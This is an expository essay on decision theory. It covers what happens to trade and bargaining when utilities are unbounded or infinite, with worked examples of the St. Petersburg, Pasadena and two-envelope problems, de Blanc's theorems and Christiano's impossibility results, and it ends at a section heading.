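# Infinite and Unbounded Utilities in Trade and Bargaining

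## How a trade is evaluated, and four ways infinity enters

An agent considering a trade normally compares her expected utility with the trade to her expected utility without it, and accepts if the first is larger. Utility is a numerical measure of how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Economists use this comparison to explain prices and bargains, and philosophers use it as a standard of rational choice.

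The comparison assumes that both numbers exist and are finite. This assumption may fail if nothing limits how good an outcome can get, if the agent ranks one good above any quantity of another, or if value is a sum over an infinite universe. Decision theorists have argued about such cases since the eighteenth century, mostly for a single agent facing a single gamble. Much less of the literature deals with two agents who have to reach an agreement.

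### An ordinary trade

A farmer has a field that will yield 100 sacks of grain if it rains and nothing if it stays dry, and the probability of rain is ½. A miller with 100 sacks in store offers to buy the whole harvest in advance. The harvest is a prospect, which means a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A certain payment of 36 sacks is a prospect too, with one outcome of probability 1. If a prospect has outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its expected utility is

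EU = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + …

Suppose the farmer's utility for holding x sacks is √x, so that each further sack matters less to her than the one before, while the miller's utility is the number of sacks. Without a deal, the farmer's expected utility is ½·√100 + ½·√0 = 5 and the miller's is 100. If the miller pays 36 sacks for the harvest, the farmer has a certain utility of √36 = 6. The miller keeps 64 sacks and gets the harvest, for an expected utility of ½·164 + ½·64 = 114, so both accept. The farmer would accept any price above 25 sacks and the miller any price below 50. These ranges overlap because the farmer is risk-averse and the miller is risk-neutral.

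The farmer's gain of 1 and the miller's gain of 14 don't show that the miller did better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that a utility function u and any rescaled version a·u + b (with a positive) describe the same preferences. If the farmer's utilities are multiplied by 1,000 and increased by 7, she compares 6,007 with 5,007 and still accepts, but her gain is now 1,000. Similarly, two people can rank three holidays identically, down to the odds they would take between them, even if one loves the top choice and the other only dislikes it least. Rescaling doesn't change either party's decision, because each compares only their own utilities. Anyone who wants to add the parties' gains must first choose a common scale, a step economists call normalization.

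*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) treats situations of this kind, with one buyer and one seller, as a two-person game. A bargaining problem consists of the pairs of utilities that the parties can reach together and the pair they get if they fail to agree, called the disagreement point. Here the disagreement point is (5, 100), with the farmer's utility first. Selling the harvest for 36 sacks gives (6, 114), and the gains from trade are the differences, 1 and 14.

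Some deals leave part of the possible gain unused. Suppose the farmer sells a claim to 52 of the 100 sacks she hopes to harvest, for 16 sacks now. She ends up with 64 sacks if it rains and 16 if it does not, so her expected utility is ½·8 + ½·4 = 6, the same as before, but the miller's falls to 110. A deal is Pareto-optimal if no other deal would make one party better off without making the other worse off, so this deal is not Pareto-optimal. Selling the whole harvest is Pareto-optimal at every price from 25 to 50, so Pareto optimality does not settle the price. One way to choose a price is Nash's solution, the deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains.

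### The axioms behind the numbers

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave a reason for ranking prospects by expected utility. They proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions behaves as if she maximized the expectation of some utility function. A useful reading of "preference" for trade comes from *When No Price Is Right*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in which an agent finds Y at least as good as X if she is willing to give up X to receive Y.

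Two of the conditions require that the agent can rank any two prospects and that her rankings do not run in a circle. The other two matter more here. Write λp + (1 − λ)r for the prospect that gives p with probability λ and r otherwise. In the form that Lehmann, in *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, gives them, they are:

- Independence: if the agent prefers p to q, then she prefers λp + (1 − λ)r to λq + (1 − λ)r, for any r and any λ strictly between 0 and 1.
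- Continuity: if she prefers p to q and q to r, then there are probabilities α and β, strictly between 0 and 1, such that she prefers αp + (1 − α)r to q, and q to βp + (1 − β)r.

By independence, a farmer who prefers 36 sacks to her harvest also prefers a coin toss between 36 sacks and a mule to a coin toss between her harvest and that mule, because the mule is common to both. Continuity concerns gambles between the best and worst of three options. It requires that such a gamble be better than the middle option when the chance of the best is high enough, and worse when that chance is low enough. At some chance in between, she finds the gamble exactly as good as the middle option, so everything can be priced in odds. Schervish and colleagues study preferences that violate continuity, which they call non-Archimedean, and find that some prospects then have no fair price.

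The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory states the theorem for a finite set of outcomes, which covers the harvest but not a prospect with infinitely many possible outcomes. Many of the problems arise from such prospects.

### Utility without a ceiling

The farmer's utility function is already unbounded. For any number, some quantity of grain has a higher utility for her. But each quantity has a finite utility, so any prospect with finitely many outcomes has a finite expected utility, and she can compare any two such prospects. Independence and continuity both hold, because the expected utility of a mixture of prospects is the same mixture of their expected utilities.

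She can also evaluate some prospects with infinitely many outcomes. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads, and pays her 2ⁿ sacks if that happens on toss n. The prizes have no upper limit, but toss n contributes only (½)ⁿ·√(2ⁿ) to her expected utility. These contributions shrink fast enough to add up to about 2.41, which is her utility for 5.8 sacks. If she had nothing else, she would swap the game for six sacks.

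The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* makes a stronger claim, that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms already force utility to be bounded. If a prize had infinite utility, any chance of it would beat a cheque for $2, which the continuity axiom rules out. The entry concludes that no prize can have infinite utility, and therefore that the utility function has a ceiling. The last step does not follow for single outcomes, because a function such as √x is finite everywhere but has no ceiling. It needs a further assumption about which prospects the agent has to rank. Russell and Isaacs (2020) supply that assumption in *Infinite Prospects* when they set out the standard argument that unbounded finite utilities produce a prospect of infinite expected utility, given preferences over "a rich enough space of prospects". A commenter on Christiano's *Impossibility results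 for unbounded utilities* (2022) likewise attributes the problem to utilities whose average diverges under the agent's probabilities, and unbounded utility seemed basically fine to that commenter as long as extreme outcomes are unlikely enough.

That is right, but a trader does not choose which prospects she is offered, because the other party writes the contract. If her utility is unbounded, then for every n there is some outcome worth at least 2ⁿ to her, and it is mathematically possible for the other party to offer that outcome with probability (½)ⁿ.

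### Expectations that are infinite or undefined

That offer is the St. Petersburg gamble. Someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads, and the player gets a prize worth 2ⁿ units of utility if this happens on toss n. The expected utility is

½·2 + ¼·4 + ⅛·8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which exceeds every finite number. Every possible prize is finite, and most are small: the player gets 2 units half the time, and no more than 4 units three times out of four.

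Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in a letter of 1713, using dice and money prizes. In 1728 Gabriel Cramér replaced the dice with a coin and proposed that the value of money might grow only as its square root. His version paid half as much as the farmer's game, so its expected utility was about 1.71, which is the utility of 1.71² ≈ 2.9 coins. (The encyclopedia mistakenly gives 2.9 as the expected utility.) Daniel Bernoulli published a similar solution in 1738, using a logarithm instead of a square root, in the journal of the St. Petersburg academy, from which the paradox takes its name. Both solutions work for money but fail in general, as Karl Menger showed in 1934, because larger prizes can make up for the slower growth in value. If the farmer gets 4ⁿ sacks instead of 2ⁿ, their value under Cramér's rule is √(4ⁿ) = 2ⁿ, and the sum is again 1 + 1 + 1 + ….

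Richard Jeffrey objected that anyone who offers this gamble is a liar, since no bank is large enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the paradox collects the replies that the prizes need not be money or goods of any kind, and that the bank ends up owing a finite amount whatever the coin does. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson add that the player need not believe the promise, because any probability above zero that the promise will be kept, multiplied by an infinite expectation, is still infinite.

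With the gamble, the comparison that begins a trade breaks down, because one side of it is no longer a number. Continuity also fails. The farmer prefers the gamble to 36 sacks and 36 sacks to nothing, but she does not prefer the 36 sacks to any chance of the gamble, however small. Independence still holds for mixtures of finitely many prospects, but not in the extended form that Russell and Isaacs call Countable Independence, which allows infinitely many. In their argument, the gamble is better than each of its prizes, since all of them are finite. The gamble is a mixture of those prizes and, trivially, also a mixture of infinitely many copies of itself. Replacing each prize with a copy of the gamble improves every component, so by Countable Independence the gamble is better than itself.

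An expectation can also fail to exist. In the Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced in 2004, a coin is tossed until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n units when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n when n is even. The expected utility is 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …, which adds up to about 0.69 in that order. If two negative terms follow each positive one, the same terms add up to half as much. Other orders can give any total, including plus or minus infinity. Nover and Hájek imagine the payoffs written on a stack of cards that is dropped and picked up in a different order. The game is still the same, so no order is more correct than the others, and a trader has no expected utility to compare with a price.

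### An outcome worth infinitely more than another

The next difficulty arises with only three outcomes. Lehmann describes a patient who can do nothing and die within weeks, or undergo surgery that ends either in a long and happy life or in death on the operating table. If the patient prefers surgery at any chance of success above zero, the long life has infinite value relative to a few more weeks. Continuity then fails for the same reason as with the St. Petersburg gamble, because no positive chance of success is low enough to make the patient decline. Pascal's wager has the same structure, with eternal bliss in place of the long life.

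Independence can still hold in this case. Russell and Isaacs imagine Maggie, for whom a trip to the aquarium is infinitely better than a trip to the park, relative to staying at home. She compares two prospects by their probability of the aquarium and uses the probability of the park only to break ties. A single real number for each prospect can't represent this ranking, but a pair of numbers can. The ranking satisfies even Countable Independence.

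Infinite value and unbounded utility are therefore different, since Maggie has a best outcome and the farmer does not. Lehmann shows this using Robert Aumann's argument against unbounded utility. If utility had no upper limit, then for any chance of winning, however small, some prize would be good enough that a person would give up a long and happy life for that chance of the prize and otherwise death. Aumann found this unreasonable. His argument does not apply to someone for whom the long life is both infinitely valuable and the best possible outcome.

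It is unclear whether people have such preferences. Many say they would not accept any risk of death for $10, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory observes that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. If the farmer did value her daughter's life infinitely more than grain, no number of sacks would compensate her for an additional one-in-a-billion risk of losing her daughter.

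### A universe with no finite total

The remaining difficulty arises when an agent cares about everyone's welfare and values a world by adding it up, generation by generation. It requires no gamble or priceless good. If each generation contributes 1 unit and the generations never end, the total is 1 + 1 + 1 + …. This is the same series as in the St. Petersburg gamble, except that each 1 is now the welfare of a generation that certainly exists rather than a large prize multiplied by a small probability.

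If this agent is offered a deal that gives one generation an extra unit and makes no one worse off, the total becomes 2 + 1 + 1 + …, which is no larger. An agent who compared only totals would be indifferent to this deal and to every other deal with finite local effects. She would also violate Strong Pareto, the condition that making one generation better off and none worse off is an improvement. *Problems and solutions in infinite ethics* describes such worlds as infinite lists of utilities, one entry per generation, and presents several theorems showing that no ranking of the lists is reasonable in every respect one would want.

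The step that fails here is adding up an outcome's parts to get a single number. It comes before the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which can still be satisfied. An agent who is indifferent between all outcomes, for example, satisfies independence and continuity. The failure matters most for acausal trade, in which agents who cannot affect or contact each other cooperate by each acting on a prediction of what the other does, because an infinite universe may contain infinitely many such partners. A ceiling on utility would make the expected utility of the St. Petersburg gamble finite, but it does not help here if it applies only to each generation separately. The lists in *Problems and solutions in infinite ethics* already have such a ceiling, and their totals still diverge.

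## Deals with an infinite or undefined expected value

Suppose a seller offers a buyer a St. Petersburg gamble with its prizes in coins, each worth one unit of utility to both of them. If the buyer pays a fee of f coins, her expected gain is

½·(2 − f) + ¼·(4 − f) + ⅛·(8 − f) + … = (1 + 1 + 1 + …) − f

which is infinite for every f. She should accept at a fee of ten coins and also at a fee of a million, although at a million she comes out ahead only if the first heads falls on toss 20 or later. The probability of that is 1 in 524,288. The seller's expected gain is the same sum with the signs reversed, so he should refuse every fee. A price normally lies somewhere between the least the seller would take and the most the buyer would pay, and here neither of those amounts exists.

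The odds of getting the gamble stop mattering too, because a half chance of it contributes ½ + ½ + ½ + …, which is still infinite. Ord (2025) points out in *Evaluating the Infinite* that the standard theory gives the same value to the gamble, a half chance of it, and a version with all the prizes doubled. In a harsher example, Christiano compares a 1% chance of the gamble and a 99% chance of a billion years of torture with a 99% chance of the gamble and a 1% chance of the torture. If the torture has a finite disutility, both prospects have infinite expected utility, and an agent who ranks them by expected utility is indifferent between them.

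Ord replaces the single value ∞ with the hyperreals, an extension of the real numbers that contains infinitely many sizes of infinity. He gives the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … one of these values, ω. A chance p of the St. Petersburg gamble is then worth p·log₂(ω), because only about log₂(ω) of the prizes are no larger than ω. Halving the chance halves the value, and a fee of ten coins lowers it by ten. The gambles can therefore be ranked again, but they still have no finite price. For any finite fee f, log₂(ω) − f exceeds every finite number, so the buyer still accepts any fee in coins and the seller still refuses it.

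### From one gamble to every decision

Even a tiny chance of a St. Petersburg gamble gives an agent's whole prospect an infinite expectation, as long as the rest of it is finite, so the gamble can affect her choices even when she isn't buying it. Take the farmer who was deciding whether to sell her harvest for 36 sacks. Suppose she thinks there is one chance in a billion that a stranger will give her a gamble next year that pays 4ⁿ sacks with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Her expected utility is now infinite whether she keeps the harvest, sells it for 36 sacks, sells it for one sack, or gives it away.

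If an agent's utility has no lower limit either, a deal may also carry a small chance of the opposite gamble, in which she loses 2ⁿ units of utility with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Her expected utility is then ∞ − ∞, which is undefined.

### Why simplicity priors make this the normal case

An agent could avoid this by giving such gambles a probability of exactly zero. That is hard for an agent who starts from a simplicity prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 as a way of assigning probabilities before seeing evidence. Each computer program that might be generating the agent's observations gets a nonzero probability, roughly 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. A program's length hardly limits the size of the numbers it can produce, so a program only a few bits longer can produce enormously more utility.

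de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, turned this into a theorem. The environment is an unknown function that takes whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one, k. She gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results so far, and some computable rule sets a floor under these probabilities. Her utility for the output is computable and unbounded. The proof that the expected utility of k does not converge has three steps:

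1. Number all the programs, and let B(j) be the largest output that any of the first j programs gives on input k. Like the busy beaver numbers of computability theory, B exceeds every computable function infinitely often.
2. For each program that gives an output on k, build a hypothesis that reproduces all the known results and, on any new input, returns something whose utility is at least as large in size as that output. Some of these hypotheses therefore have utilities of size B(j).
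3. The probability of a hypothesis built from the first j programs is at least 1/q(j), for some computable function q. Since B(j) exceeds q(j) infinitely often, infinitely many hypotheses contribute 1 or more, in absolute value, to the expected utility.

A series with infinitely many terms of size 1 or more can't converge. The expected value of a bounded utility function always converges, so under such a prior a computable utility function has finite expectations exactly when it is bounded.

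de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent who interacts with her environment step by step and compares whole policies. If her utility is unbounded above in a way that a program can verify, every policy has an expected utility that is infinite or undefined. If it is unbounded in both directions, every policy's expected utility is undefined. The theorem assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, which de Blanc compares to caring about one's perception of one's family instead of the family. He lists four ways out: a utility function of some other kind, an uncomputable utility function, a smaller set of hypotheses, or a bounded utility. The uncomputable option does work in at least one case. If the utility of a sequence of perceptions is the length of the shortest program that prints it, utility is unbounded and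 every policy has a finite expectation. It is hard to see who would want that utility function, though.

Hänni's unfinished draft *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* considers an agent who cares about the number of long happy lives, which is meant to be closer to values people hold. Consider a program that contains all her past observations as a fixed list and then simulates such a life m↑↑↑m times. In Knuth's arrow notation, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, all 3s, more than seven trillion levels high. The fixed list takes C bits, which may be huge but is the same for every m, and specifying m takes about log₂ m more. The prior probability is then about 2⁻ᶜ/m, so the program with parameter m contributes about 2⁻ᶜ·(m↑↑↑m)/m lives to the expectation, which grows without limit as m increases. No past evidence counts against the program, because its list already contains that evidence.

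The arithmetic in the draft is slightly loose. Probabilities proportional to 1/m don't add up to a finite total, so specifying m takes a little more than log₂ m bits, though the difference is negligible compared with m↑↑↑m. The metaphysics is more open to question, because the argument assumes that a simulated life counts as a life. The draft suggests that any utility function would work if a program can find universes of provably high utility, but it notes the unsolved problem that the search itself might have to simulate universes full of suffering.

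AIXI, the theoretical agent that inspired de Blanc's papers, maximizes expected reward under a simplicity prior. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends it to other utility functions but requires them to be continuous, meaning that histories which agree for long enough have nearly equal utilities. Without this condition there may be no best policy. In one example, the agent ought to take a certain action eventually, but waiting one more step is always better. If an agent has finitely many possible actions and percepts, a standard theorem about compact spaces implies that any utility function continuous on the infinite histories is bounded, so the condition also excludes de Blanc's cases.

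### Two prices for the Pasadena game

Expected utility theory implies that a buyer should pay any finite price for the St. Petersburg gamble, but it doesn't determine what she should pay for the Pasadena game. The terms of the Pasadena game's expectation, 1, −½, ⅓, −¼ and so on, add up to ln 2 (about 0.69) in the order of the tosses, but the total depends on the order because the positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative terms to minus infinity.

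Imagine a seller who lists four winning outcomes, then one losing outcome, then the next four winning ones:

1 + ⅓ + ⅕ + 1/7 − ½ + 1/9 + … = 2·ln 2 ≈ 1.39

The buyer lists four losing outcomes after each winning one:

1 − ½ − ¼ − 1/6 − ⅛ + ⅓ − … = 0

Each list contains every outcome exactly once, with the correct payoff and probability. The seller asks for 1.39 coins and the buyer says the game is worth nothing, but neither has made an arithmetic error.

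Reordering the terms can produce any other price too. For a price of 2, the winning terms are added until the sum passes 2, which takes eight of them, then losing terms are added until it falls below 2, which takes one, and the two steps repeat. The terms shrink toward zero, so the overshoots do too, and the sum converges to 2.

Nover and Hájek's *Vexing expectations* (2004) rejects the reply that the coin itself supplies an order, since toss 1 comes before toss 2. It also rejects proposals to limit decision theory to finitely many states or to bounded utilities. Kenny Easwaran offered another reason for ln 2 in 2008. As the number of plays grows, the probability that a player's average payoff is close to ln 2 approaches 1. He called ln 2 the weak expectation of the game and argued that it should also set the price of a single play, because a buyer who repeatedly pays more will very probably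 lose overall.

Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, object that Easwaran's argument depends on the phrase "very probably". It allows the buyer to neglect outcomes of very small probability, and the value of the game depends on which ones she neglects. What remains of the repeated game is infinitely good if she leaves out the worst outcomes and infinitely bad if she leaves out the best. A defender could require her to leave out the best and worst outcomes evenly, but that would assume a privileged way of choosing what to neglect, just as others had assumed a privileged order. The objection seems right for traders with unbounded utility. For traders with bounded utility, Sprenger and Heesen do recover ln 2 as the price of the averaged game.

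### Comparing deals state by state

Nover and Hájek also described the Altadena game, which pays one coin more than the Pasadena game whatever the outcome of the tosses. A trader who swaps Altadena for Pasadena is therefore certain to lose a coin. Yet Hájek and Nover (2008), in *Complex Expectations*, report a proof by Terrence Fine that the standard axioms are consistent with any finite values for the two games, so a trader can make that swap without violating them. In *Perplexing expectations*, they suggest that further axioms might settle how the two games compare.

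Mark Colyvan argued in *No Expectations* (2006), according to the abstract on PhilArchive, that dominance reasoning can give the correct answer where standard decision theory fails. His later proposal, relative expectation theory, extends this idea to deals where neither one is better in every state. Suppose two deals depend on the same states, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and pay aᵢ and bᵢ in state i. Instead of computing two expectations and subtracting, the agent subtracts inside each state and then takes the expectation:

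p₁·(a₁ − b₁) + p₂·(a₂ − b₂) + …

She prefers the first deal if this is positive. For ordinary deals the answer is the same as before, and for some of the others there is now an answer where there was none:

| First deal | Second deal | Relative expectation of the first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altadena game | Pasadena game on the same tosses | 1 |
| St. Petersburg gamble | The same gamble with a fee of 10 | 10 |
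| St. Petersburg gamble | A half chance of the same gamble | +∞ |
| St. Petersburg gamble | 1,000 coins for certain | +∞ |
| Pasadena game | No deal | Undefined |
| St. Petersburg gamble on the first heads | St. Petersburg gamble on the first tails of the same coin | Undefined |

With relative expectation, fees and odds matter again. The Pasadena game still has no price, because comparing it with not playing means subtracting zero from each payoff, which leaves the original series. A trader can use relative expectation to price an upgrade from Pasadena to Altadena, but not to decide whether to enter either game.

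The method can't compare the two gambles in the last row, which offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, except that one counts heads and the other counts tails. If the first toss is heads, the heads version pays 2 and the tails version has an infinite expectation. If it is tails, the reverse holds. The overall expected difference is therefore ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. It remains undefined even if one version pays one coin more on every prize, so the method can't rank a gamble against a slightly better one unless the two depend on the tosses in the same way.

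If the farmer's chance of meeting the stranger is one in a billion whether or not she sells, the stranger's gamble cancels in every state and she only has to compare the grain. But if selling raises that chance even slightly, say because she will have to travel to the mill, the difference is infinite and outweighs any quantity of grain. Under a simplicity prior, exact cancellation looks unlikely.

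### Christiano's impossibility results

Perhaps the fault lies in insisting on numbers. A trader could drop expected utility and simply say which prospects she prefers. Christiano's results show that this doesn't remove the conflict. They concern a bare preference relation over prospects and don't assume a utility function. The simplest one doesn't even assume that the trader can compare every pair of prospects, or that her preferences are transitive. It uses three properties:

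- Antisymmetry: she never prefers A to B and also B to A.
- Unbounded Utilities: there is a baseline outcome X₀ and an endless sequence X₁, X₂, X₃, … such that she prefers a coin toss between X₀ and X₁ to X₀ for certain, a coin toss between X₀ and X₂ to X₁ for certain, a coin toss between X₀ and X₃ to X₂ for certain, and so on. Roughly, each outcome is more than twice as good as the one before.
- Dominance: if she prefers each of B₁, B₂, … to the corresponding member of A₁, A₂, …, she prefers a mixture of the Bs to a mixture of the As with the same probabilities, even if there are infinitely many of them.

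The proof begins with the prospect

P = ½X₀ + ¼X₁ + ⅛X₂ + 1/16 X₃ + …

Replace X₀ with the coin toss that she prefers to it, then do the same for X₁, X₂ and the rest. By Dominance she prefers the result, which is

½(½X₀ + ½X₁) + ¼(½X₀ + ½X₂) + ⅛(½X₀ + ½X₃) + …

Collecting the terms gives X₀ probability ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 + … = ½, X₁ probability ¼, X₂ probability ⅛, and so on, which is P again. So she prefers P to itself, which Antisymmetry forbids. The proof doesn't use numerical utilities, so utilities in a richer number system, such as the hyperreals, can't satisfy all three properties either.

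One could reply that Dominance asks too much of infinite mixtures. A second theorem replaces it with Weak Dominance: a mixture whose components are all better than some fixed outcome is better than that outcome, and likewise for worse. The price of the weaker assumption is a stronger one elsewhere, that outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Consider a contract that pays +1, −3, +9, −27, … with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛, 1/16, …. (The numbers are only an illustration, and the theorem needs nothing more than alternating outcomes that each matter more than twice as much as the last.)

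The buyer sorts the contract's possible payoffs into bundles. With probability ¾ she gets a bundle that pays +1 with probability ⅔ and −3 otherwise, which is worth −⅓. With probability 3/16 she gets one that pays +9 with probability ⅔ and −27 otherwise, which is worth −3. All later bundles have negative value too, so by Weak Dominance the contract is worse than no deal.

The seller groups the same payoffs, with the same probabilities, differently. The seller gains 1 with probability ½. With probability ⅜, the seller gets a bundle that pays −3 two times in three and +9 otherwise, which is worth +1 on average. The next bundle is worth +9, and every later one is positive. Grouped this way, the contract is also better than no deal.

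A variant has outcomes +1, −2, +4, −8, …, with the same probabilities as before, so the terms of the expectation are ½, −½, ½, −½, …. Pairing the outcomes from the start makes each pair exactly as good as no deal. Setting the first outcome aside and pairing the rest leaves a half chance of gaining 1, with everything else as good as no deal. This violates the principle that someone who is indifferent between no deal and each component of a mixture should also be indifferent between no deal and the mixture.

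In a follow-up, Christiano returned to outcomes that are unbounded in one direction only and used a weaker form of Dominance, by which replacing components with ones that are no better can't improve the mixture. He added transitivity and a principle he called Intermediate mixtures: if A is worse than B, then a chance of B and otherwise A is strictly better than A and strictly worse than B. Take

P = ⅓X₀ + 2/9 X₁ + 4/27 X₂ + 8/81 X₃ + …

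Q = 1/9 X₀ + 8/27 X₁ + 16/81 X₂ + …

P is the same as a ¼ chance of X₀ and a ¾ chance of Q. A few lines of arithmetic establish that Q is better than X₀, so Q should be better than P. But start with P and replace X₁ with X₀, which is no improvement. The result equals

1/9 X₀ + 8/27 (½X₀ + ½X₂) + 16/81 (½X₀ + ½X₃) + …

Replacing the first bracket in P with X₁, the next with X₂, and so on produces Q. None of these replacements is an improvement, so P is at least as good as Q, which is a contradiction.

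Each way of avoiding the contradiction gives up something a trader would want. Christiano considers rejecting Unbounded Utilities the easiest, but that property describes what the trader wants, and it isn't obvious that she can reject it. If she gives up Dominance and treats all infinitely good prospects as incomparable, she no longer cares about an extra dollar in every state, or about doubling the probability of every good outcome. If she ignores small probabilities, even the finite version of Dominance fails, because mixing two prospects with others can push an outcome's probability below her threshold and reverse her preference. Allowing arbitrarily bad outcomes but no arbitrarily good ones avoids the contradiction with Weak Dominance, but ordinary Dominance still fails.

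The drastic option is to stop having preferences over probability distributions. A trader without such preferences would have no way to evaluate a contract, at least until someone develops a replacement for them. Christiano thought this option was the most appealing one for someone committed to unbounded utilities, though he later became more sympathetic to giving up Dominance.

One commenter thought the results proved less than they seemed to. Every theory gives strange answers about the St. Petersburg gamble, so a strange answer there is weak evidence against any one theory. Perhaps Dominance should not apply to gambles that are better than each of their possible results. This restriction is plausible for strict Dominance but harder to accept for Weak Dominance, because a trader who restricts Weak Dominance this way has to accept that a contract made up entirely of bundles she would pay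 to avoid may be no worse than nothing. Russell and Isaacs also argue that the reasons for accepting such principles for finitely many components carry over to infinitely many.

### Utilities that are integrable under the agent's probabilities

Another reply is that the proofs are correct but don't apply. It comes from the commenter who found unbounded utilities basically fine if extreme outcomes are unlikely enough. The exact requirement is that utility be integrable with respect to the agent's probabilities, meaning that its expected absolute value is finite. The farmer's coin game with prizes of 2ⁿ sacks meets this requirement, even though her utility has no upper bound.

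If an agent considers only prospects with finite expected utility, ordinary reasoning won't lead her to any others. A mixture of finitely many such prospects still has a finite expectation. So does a prospect that she updates on new evidence, because learning that an event of probability q has occurred multiplies her probabilities by at most 1/q. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require only finite mixtures, so the agent can decline to have preferences about Christiano's P, which is an infinite mixture.

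Christiano granted that his proofs assume preferences over arbitrary probability distributions, but he doubted that anyone's real beliefs avoid divergent expected values. The expected number of happy people in the universe seemed to him to diverge under his own uncertainty, just as the expected payoff of the St. Petersburg gamble does. He also found it strange to call such outcomes unlikely and then have no preferences about them even in a thought experiment. Another participant replied that an agent can imagine a long St. Petersburg game and still believe that its probability falls faster than its description grows.

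The disagreement is largely about priors. The commenter who raised integrability accepted de Blanc's theorem that a simplicity prior violates it for every unbounded computable utility function. An agent with a different prior, whose probabilities fall quickly enough as the stakes rise, can keep an unbounded utility function and still assign finite expected values to her deals.

### Preferences without real-valued prices

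Schervish and colleagues define preference by willingness to trade and ask what kind of number could represent an agent's trades. Their main conditions are that her willingness to trade depends only on the net change in her holdings, that she accepts any finite combination of trades she accepts separately, and that she prefers more to less, state by state.

They prove that, under these conditions, there is a linear function that agrees with her trades, if its values may be nonstandard numbers, which include infinite and infinitesimal ones. Linear means that doubling a holding doubles its value and that the value of two holdings together is the sum of their values. If she can't yet compare some holdings, there is a way to complete her preferences consistently. If someone later offers her new kinds of contract, she can extend her valuation to cover them without revising it. With some further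 assumptions, the function is an expected utility.

One example involves no large stakes. An agent thinks a coin is almost fair. Offered equal payoffs, she would rather bet on heads than on tails, but if either side pays even slightly more, she bets on that side. Her preference for heads is worth something to her, but less than any positive amount of money. No real-valued price can express this, but a nonstandard price can, for example if she assigns heads a probability of ½ plus an infinitesimal.

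The theorem gives a trader some of what she wanted in the earlier cases. If her valuation puts the St. Petersburg gamble above every finite sum, then by linearity a half chance at it is worth exactly half as much, and the gamble with a ten-coin fee is worth ten coins less. Altadena is always worth one coin more than Pasadena, which rules out Fine's perverse swap. But the theorem doesn't fix the value of Pasadena itself. The game has no largest win or loss, so no contract with bounded payoffs is better than it in every state, or worse in every state. A trader who starts with valuations of bounded contracts can therefore extend them by giving Pasadena any value she likes, and the buyer and the seller from before may both be coherent.

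None of this contradicts Christiano, because Schervish and colleagues require consistency only for finite combinations of trades. They stop there because an infinite sum of infinitesimals may have no value. Let ε be an infinitesimal and consider the sum ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/8 + …. In the real numbers, the analogous series adds up to the least upper bound of its partial sums. Here the partial sums have no least upper bound, because ε is an upper bound, but so is ε − ε², and every upper bound has a smaller one below it. Their probabilities are only finitely additive for the same reason. Their agent can value a contract with infinitely many possible payoffs as a whole, but she can't in general calculate its value by adding up the payoffs one at a time.

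## Why both sides can want the same swap

Two people can each calculate a finite expected gain from a swap even when one person's gain is always the other's loss. The standard example is the two-envelope exchange, in which one envelope holds twice as much money as the other. Broome (1995), in *The two-envelope paradox*, found proper probability distributions over the amounts for which the puzzle remains, although some had suggested that using proper probabilities would remove it.

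In one of his versions, someone picks a number n = 0, 1, 2, … with probability 2ⁿ/3ⁿ⁺¹, puts 2ⁿ dollars in one envelope and 2ⁿ⁺¹ in another, and gives one at random to Anne and the other to Ben. The pair is 1 and 2 dollars with probability 1/3, 2 and 4 with probability 2/9, 4 and 8 with probability 4/27, and so on, with each pair two-thirds as likely as the one before. The probabilities add up to 1. Anne and Ben know all this, and their utility is the number of dollars they end up with. Each looks inside their own envelope and decides whether to swap.

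Suppose Anne finds 8 dollars. The pair is either 4 and 8, with prior probability 12/81, or 8 and 16, with prior probability 8/81. She had an even chance of getting the 8 in both cases, so the odds are still 12 to 8. Ben therefore has 4 dollars with probability 3/5 and 16 with probability 2/5, which is worth 8.80 on average. The same calculation works for any amount x greater than 1:

3/5·(x/2) + 2/5·(2x) = 1.1x

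If Anne finds 1 dollar, she knows that Ben has 2. So she wants to swap whatever she finds, and so does Ben.

Neither has made an arithmetic mistake. If they played many rounds and Anne swapped only when she found 8 dollars, she would gain about 80 cents per swap. Ben would do equally well by swapping only when he found 8. When Anne swaps 8 for 16, Ben loses 8 dollars, but over all the rounds in which he finds 16, his gains from swapping 16 for 32 outweigh these losses. Anne loses when she swaps 32 for 16, but she makes up for it when she swaps 32 for 64. In the same way, gains at the next larger amount cover every loss.

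| Amount found | Probability of finding it | Expected gain from swapping | Probability × gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/6 | 1.00 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 5/18 | 0.20 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 5/27 | 0.40 | 0.074 |
| 8 | 10/81 | 0.80 | 0.099 |
| 16 | 20/243 | 1.60 | 0.132 |

From the third row on, each entry in the last column is a third larger than the one above it, so the column has an infinite total. The expected contents of an envelope are also infinite, because for k ≥ 1 the amount 2ᵏ contributes (5/12)·(4/3)ᵏ dollars to the expectation, and these contributions grow without limit.

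### A largest amount removes the paradox

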